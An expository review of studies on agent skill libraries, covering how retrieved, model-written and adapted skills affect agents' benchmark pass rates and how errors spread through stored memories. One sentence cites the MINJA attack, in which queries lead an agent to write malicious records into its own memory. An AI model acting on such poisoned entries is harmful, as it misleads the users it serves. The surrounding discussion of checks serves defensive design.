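A skill can match the topic of a task and still leave out the difficult part. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill and searched 37,596 published skills for alternatives. A language model ranked the alternatives by relevance, and three agents tried each of the top five.

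| Agent | No skill | SkillsBench skill | Most relevant published skill | First choice after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 20.3% |

One task was to clean up laboratory results that used different units. The skill ranked most relevant was a medical unit converter, but it required the agent to know which units the data was in. The agent had to work that out as part of the task, by checking which values were physiologically plausible. A lower-ranked skill for cleaning clinical data included the reference ranges needed for this check.

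To find such skills, Cheng and colleagues had a model split each task into operations. A skill scored 1 for each operation it fully supported, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for none and −1 for a conflict with the task's requirements. Reranking the five candidates by their average score raised the pass rate of the first choice by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points. Each condition had 69 runs, so the gain was only three or four more passing runs. The researchers also devised the scoring after seeing how the original ranking had performed on the same runs. The idea is sensible but needs a test on new tasks.

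Two of these agents gained 5.8 and 11.6 points from published skills even before reranking, more than the 3.0 points Claude gained from the large collection. One likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues' prompts told the agents to use the skill, so they couldn't overlook it.

A skill can also suit one agent and not another. On an exam-scheduling task, the supplied skills recommended integer programming, an exact but demanding method. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time on all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts with the skills, in one case by switching to a simpler method when its solver failed.

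### Why did a larger pool do no harm in another study?

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with Claude's losses. Agents attempted SkillsBench tasks with a pool of skills that always included the correct one. As the pool grew from 5 to 100 skills, the share of the skills used that were correct (precision) fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, averaged over two agents. Yet the pass rate went from 36.4% to 39.3%.

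Much of the conflict arises because precision falls whenever an agent reads extra skills, even if it also reads the right one. Averaged over all the conditions, recall, the share of correct skills that the agents used, was about 63% with a pool of five and about 64% with a pool of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision in the larger pools was almost exactly its recall divided by the number of skills in the pool, as if it had opened every skill in about two thirds of its runs and none in the rest. It read more skills than it did with smaller pools, but missed the right one no more often.

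The two studies also use different baselines. Jiang and colleagues' smallest pool had five skills, and in the other study's five-skill condition Claude had already lost 11.9 points. Claude lost only 3.4 points more when it had to search the full collection, partly because the search missed some curated skills. Jiang and colleagues' agents were given the whole pool and didn't have to search. Neither study found a large effect from adding skills beyond the first five, as long as the right one was still available.

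Similar skills may also substitute for the correct one. With random distractors, the pass rate of GPT-5.4 in Codex rose and fell with its use of the correct skill. It passed 24.3% of its runs in the pool of five, where its recall was 41.6%, and 44.8% in the pool of 100, where its recall was 73.6%. With similar distractors, recall fell from 72.4% to 54.3% as the pool grew, but the pass rate only fell from 44.5% to 43.0%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that related skills can give partial help. Runs that break down early could also explain part of the pattern with random distractors, since they neither open the skill nor pass the task.

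Similar distractors did make the correct skill harder to identify. In a separate test with no task to carry out, an embedding search ranked the correct skill first 53.4% of the time among 100 similar skills, compared with 93.2% among 100 dissimilar ones.

A less encouraging explanation for the steady pass rate is that the skills were not helping much in the first place. The experiment had no condition without skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 34% to 39% of its runs with every pool. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same model in the same harness passed 36.0% without skills and far more with the curated ones. The two sets of tests differ in other ways, but Gemini may already have lost the benefit of the correct skill in a pool of five, so adding distractors could do little further harm. Running the same tasks with no skills, and again with only the correct ones, would test this explanation.

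## When can material written by a model be put in the library?

Model-written material can go in a library once evidence from outside the model shows that it works on the kind of task it will be used for. Who wrote the material matters much less than this evidence. Skills that agents wrote from memory had an average effect near zero, but skills that a model wrote from records of runs that had passed a task's tests raised pass rates by 11 to 29 points.

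### Skills made from successful and failed runs

That result comes from another part of the study of skill pools by Jiang and colleagues. They chose tasks that an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and collected records of both kinds of run. For each task, a model that knew which runs had passed turned five records into one skill. The records ranged from all successes to all failures. Agents then attempted the tasks five times each, with and without the skill. Codex ran GPT-5.3-Codex, and Gemini CLI ran Gemini 3.1 Pro.

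| Agent and tasks | No skill | Skill from five successes | From one success and four failures | From five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 58.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 41.0% |
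| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 56.9% | 46.2% |

A model wrote all of these skills, and those written from five failures lowered the pass rate in every row, by 2 to 11 points. One success among the five records kept the pass rate above the baseline, although the average gain was about 10 points instead of 21. The pass rate did not decline steadily between the two extremes. Codex did best on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with three successes and two failures (78.1%), but with the same mix Gemini scored slightly below its baseline on Terminal-Bench Pro (54.6%).

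Records of successful runs don't always help. Jiang and colleagues also tried adding cleaned-up records to the task instructions without turning them into a skill. With records of five successes, Codex passed 44.5% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 15 points below its baseline, but on Terminal-Bench Pro the records raised its pass rate to 73.3%. Even cleaned-up records contain dead ends and long explorations. In a sample of runs from all three benchmarks, 10.6% of those with records ran out of time or budget, compared with 4.4% with skills and 1.7% with neither.

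Short instructions not based on experience did no better than no instructions. On 26 of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, Gemini passed 47.7% of its attempts with a brief plan derived from the task's own instructions, 50.0% with neither a plan nor a skill, and 79.2% with a skill.

The agents in these experiments attempted the same tasks that the records came from. A skill made from five successes therefore describes a method that has already passed that task's tests, and the experiments measure how well an agent can repeat it. The prompt for writing skills included an instruction to leave out task-specific file paths and data, which makes it harder to copy an answer, but the method itself may still work only for that task. The large gains are good evidence for storing such skills when the same job will come up again, but weak evidence that they would help with a similar job.

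### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) evaluate a commercial service that turns agents' runs into skills. They all work at Zep, the company behind the service. Claude Opus 5.5 first attempted the tasks in three benchmarks, and the service wrote skills from the runs that passed. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks. With the skills, their pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points in all 26 combinations of model, benchmark and reasoning effort.

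The gain depended on whether Claude had solved the particular task. On a benchmark of bank customer service, the cheaper models gained 17.0 points on tasks that Claude had passed all four times, 5.0 on those it had passed one to three times, and 0.6 on those it had never passed. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, each scenario has three variants. For 48 tasks, the service had a skill from another variant of the scenario but none based on a run of the task itself. On these tasks, scores for eight of the nine model settings changed by between −1.4 and +2.1 points, and the ninth gained 9.0.

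In an earlier experiment by Chalef and colleagues, the service wrote skills from some of the tasks in a benchmark of office operations, and the models attempted 152 other tasks from it. Scores rose by 3.9 to 5.3 points in four settings and showed no clear gain in the rest.

Skills transferred much better in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Qwen3-8B, a small model, played 204 training games, and the service turned its successful runs into 22 skills. Qwen3-8B then played 134 games in rooms it had not seen. When its prompt contained one solved game about putting an object somewhere, the skills raised its success rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. On games that involved heating something, the rate rose from 4% to 65%.

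However, ALFWorld has only six types of task, so the new games needed procedures the model had already practised. A single solved game of the right type was also almost as useful as the skills. With that example in the prompt, Qwen3-8B succeeded 74.6% of the time without the skills and 82.8% with them.

An agent can also store its successful runs as examples without turning them into skills. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) attributes its gains mainly to accumulating successful examples. It recommends work on better filtering, since the quality of the examples matters as well as their number.

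### How one wrong entry spreads

Agents with a memory tend to follow the records they retrieve, which *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls experience-following. It identifies two resulting problems. In error propagation, mistakes in stored records carry over into later tasks. In misaligned experience replay, an agent follows a record that does not suit its current task. In tests of three agents on three different tasks, adding records selectively and deleting others improved performance by an average of 10 points over the baseline policies.

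Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, study similar problems in assistants that remember conversations. In one of their examples, an error develops in four steps:

1. A user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better.
2. The system stores this as a general fact, that ibuprofen is effective for headaches.
3. Later, the user has a headache and asks whether to take ibuprofen. The search ranks the success story above a stored warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma.
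4. The model recommends ibuprofen without mentioning asthma.

If the system also stores its own answers, the next search may find two entries in favour of ibuprofen, both derived from one remark about a friend. Similarly, an agent can follow a wrong entry, produce a result that looks fine, and have that run stored as a new exemplar.

Whether such errors multiply depends on how often each one produces another. Suppose that a wrong entry comes up in n later tasks, that the agent copies it with probability c, and that the library admits the result with probability a. Each wrong entry then leads directly to

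R = n × c × a

new ones on average. With 10 tasks, a 60% chance of copying and a 30% chance of admission, R is 1.8, and the number of wrong entries grows. If a stricter check admits only 5% of the bad results, R falls to 0.3, and the original error leads to about 0.4 further entries in total (0.3/0.7). Deleting bad entries early also helps because it reduces n. These numbers are only an illustration.

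Checks on new entries can't prevent every error. Ha and colleagues traced wrong answers on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, to the stage where each error began. When the system answered a question whose answer wasn't in the conversation, 97.7% of the errors began when it wrote to its memory. For questions whose answer was in the conversation, 63.8% of the errors began at retrieval, where the right entry was stored but the search missed it or ranked it too low. The method assigns each error to the earliest stage that went wrong, so some errors that began at writing may also have involved retrieval problems.

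MemGuard, a system tested by its own developers, stores facts, events and recommendations separately. It scored 89.5% for the accuracy of what it stored, compared with 61.9% for the best competitor. But MemGuard used GPT-4.1-mini, while the competitors used GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, tested on a fifth of the data, MemGuard scored 74.5%, so probably less than half of its lead came from the method. Despite its more accurate storage, MemGuard answered 59.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly, while a rival called MemOS answered 67.2%.

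Attackers can exploit the same process. Chalef and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA, in which someone with no access to an agent's memory sends the agent queries that lead it to write malicious records there.

### What different checks miss

Tests are the most useful check where they exist. Zep's service writes a new skill only from runs that a test, another outside system or an authorised person has confirmed as successful. The agent's own report of success is not enough. Each claim in the skill must cite an event in the run, and a second model checks that the event supports the claim.

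The test itself can be wrong. In the benchmark of office operations, Chalef and colleagues found checks that an agent following the written policy could not pass. Removing these checks and correcting other faults raised scores by 3.6 to 5.5 points. Using the faulty checks to select runs for a library could have excluded runs that obeyed the policy and admitted ones that broke it.

A skill can also be wrong even if every run used to create it passed. In one AppWorld scenario, some variants of the task were about songs the user had "liked and downloaded", and others were about songs "liked or downloaded". The service merged the two procedures and kept only one of the rules, and two of the model settings did worse with the skill than without it. The service does not run a finished skill before admitting it, although customers can require their own test. Testing the runs therefore doesn't replace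 testing the skill, preferably on several variants of the task.

Comparing a model's answers with known ones, as in the Medprompt library, takes less effort. But it only works for questions that someone has already answered, and it doesn't check the reasoning.

Human reviewers can notice that a true statement, such as the note about US gallons, doesn't fit the task. But SkillsBench reviewers spent half an hour on each submission, and at that rate checking the 34,198 skills in the large open-source collection would take about 17,000 hours. Zep's service admits skills automatically by default, because waiting for a person would delay their use. It does require human approval before one group of agents can share a skill with another.

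Recording where an entry came from makes mistakes easier to undo, though it doesn't show whether the entry is true. If someone deletes a run from Zep's service, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once. The service also counts a task and its retries as one piece of support, so repeated attempts at one task can't make a method look well established.

### When no automatic test exists

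Many tasks have no automated test. If the technician in Leeds uses a solution that is too weak, the tank may still look clean, and the assistant could easily record the job as a success.

Jiang and colleagues tested a similar situation. They hid the outcomes of the runs, so the model writing the skill had to infer from each record whether the agent had succeeded. With one success and four failures, hiding the outcomes lowered Codex's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 71.0% to 55.5%, below its rate with no skill. With five successes, hiding them made almost no difference (76.8% against 75.5%).

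Gemini's results were less consistent. With five successes, hiding the outcomes lowered its pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 79.2% to 42.3%. There were no failures to mistake for successes, so something else may have differed between the two conditions. On Terminal-Bench Pro, Gemini did better with outcomes hidden in three of the six mixes.

A system can learn to manage its library using its own judgement of success. In *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one model carries out tasks, and a second, the curator, adds, edits and deletes skills after each one. The curator receives the system's own judgement of whether the task succeeded, not the benchmark's. With Qwen3-8B in both roles, the success rate on ALFWorld was 61.2%, compared with 47.9% without a memory.

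But Ouyang and colleagues had trained that curator with a reward that depended partly on whether its edits helped the agent succeed at later, related tasks. An untrained Qwen3-8B curator reached only 53.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, reached 50.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from training that needed a reliable measure of success. Success is fairly easy to check for a household chore in a text game but much harder to judge for a legal memo or a treatment plan, so a library in those fields would still need people to confirm the outcomes.

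### Rewriting and removing old entries

An entry can be correct when it goes into the library and become wrong later, for example when a company changes its approval rules. Zep's service responds by changing how high a skill ranks in searches. It multiplies each skill's text-match score by a weight,

w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

where n is the number of separate tasks whose successful runs support the skill, t is the number of later uses with a confirmed outcome, s is how many of those succeeded, and k is a constant. If k is 4, a skill supported by one task starts with a weight of 0.5. Four confirmed failures reduce it to 0.25.

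A skill's weight falls only after failures, so an outdated skill will mislead some agents before its weight falls. A failure may also have nothing to do with the skill. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment can measure a skill's effect.

In *SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 maintains a library of skills that it writes from the runs of a smaller agent, Qwen2.5-7B. The system repeats tasks with one retrieved skill left out and compares the results. GPT-5.4 then uses the comparison to decide whether to keep, rewrite or remove the skill. The system tests the revised library on separate tasks before adopting it.

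| Changes allowed | Success on new ALFWorld games |
|---|---|
| No skills | 31.2% |
| Adding skills | 47.0% |
| Adding and removing | 48.3% |
| Adding and rewriting | 53.5% |
| Adding, rewriting and removing | 59.0% |

Rewriting was more useful than removal, probably because many faulty skills contained some good advice. The comparison with only adding skills needs some caution because the add-only results match those listed for Voyager, an older system, on all three reported measures. Hu and colleagues may have reused Voyager's scores, in which case other differences between the systems could explain part of the gap.

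Leaving out one skill at a time can mislead when two skills offer the same advice. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, although removing both would do harm. This may be one reason why libraries chosen only for their skills' measured usefulness scored 45.8%, while those also chosen for variety and coverage scored the full 59.0%. The method also needs many repeated runs and a way to score them, and it assumes that the mix of tasks stays fairly stable.

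### Adapting a retrieved skill to the task

A system can also combine the two sources by retrieving existing skills and having the model adapt them. In the tests with 34,000 skills, *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* tried this in three steps:

1. The agent reads the task and the retrieved skills, then attempts a solution.
2. It judges its own attempt, without access to the benchmark's tests, and considers which skills helped or misled it.
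3. It writes a new set of skills for the task, combining useful parts of the old ones.

The agent then attempts the task with the new skills.

| Tasks and model | No skills | Retrieved skills | Adapted skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.5 | 46.6% | 50.6% | 56.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
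| SkillsBench, curated skills in the collection, Claude | 35.4% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| SkillsBench, curated skills in the collection, Kimi | 21.8% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| SkillsBench, curated skills in the collection, Qwen | 20.5% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| SkillsBench, curated skills removed, Claude | 35.4% | 38.4% | 37.9% |
| SkillsBench, curated skills removed, Kimi | 21.8% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| SkillsBench, curated skills removed, Qwen | 20.5% | 19.7% | 21.5% |

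One Terminal-Bench task was to split a neural network's calculations across several processors. Claude retrieved two relevant skills but opened only one, and its program worked only on a single processor. The adapted skill combined one skill's way of dividing the work with a programming technique from the other, and Claude passed all the tests with it.

Adaptation helped less when the collection contained no skill made for the task. Claude lost half a point, while Kimi and Qwen gained 3.3 and 1.8 points. The study therefore describes refinement as multiplying the quality of existing skills, not generating new knowledge. Kimi's score fell from 33.5% to 26.7% even though its search could find the curated skills, which doesn't fit this pattern. The study suggests that Kimi may have misjudged which skills were useful.

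Some of the improvement may come from the practice attempt, since no condition tested practice without retrieved skills. Practice alone is unlikely to explain Claude's gains, because Claude also practised when the curated skills were missing and did no better. Claude also opened adapted skills more often. On Terminal-Bench, it opened at least one skill in 75% of runs with adapted skills, compared with 41% with the originals. Adaptation may therefore have helped partly by making Claude more likely to read the skills.

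Improving the skills before the task is known takes less work because the system does it once instead of before every task. In the study's test, a model invented practice questions for each skill, compared an agent's answers with and without the skill, and revised it. Claude's pass rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 61.4% to 63.3%, about half the gain from adapting skills to the task. Without the task, the model could make a skill clearer but could not identify which parts the agent would need.
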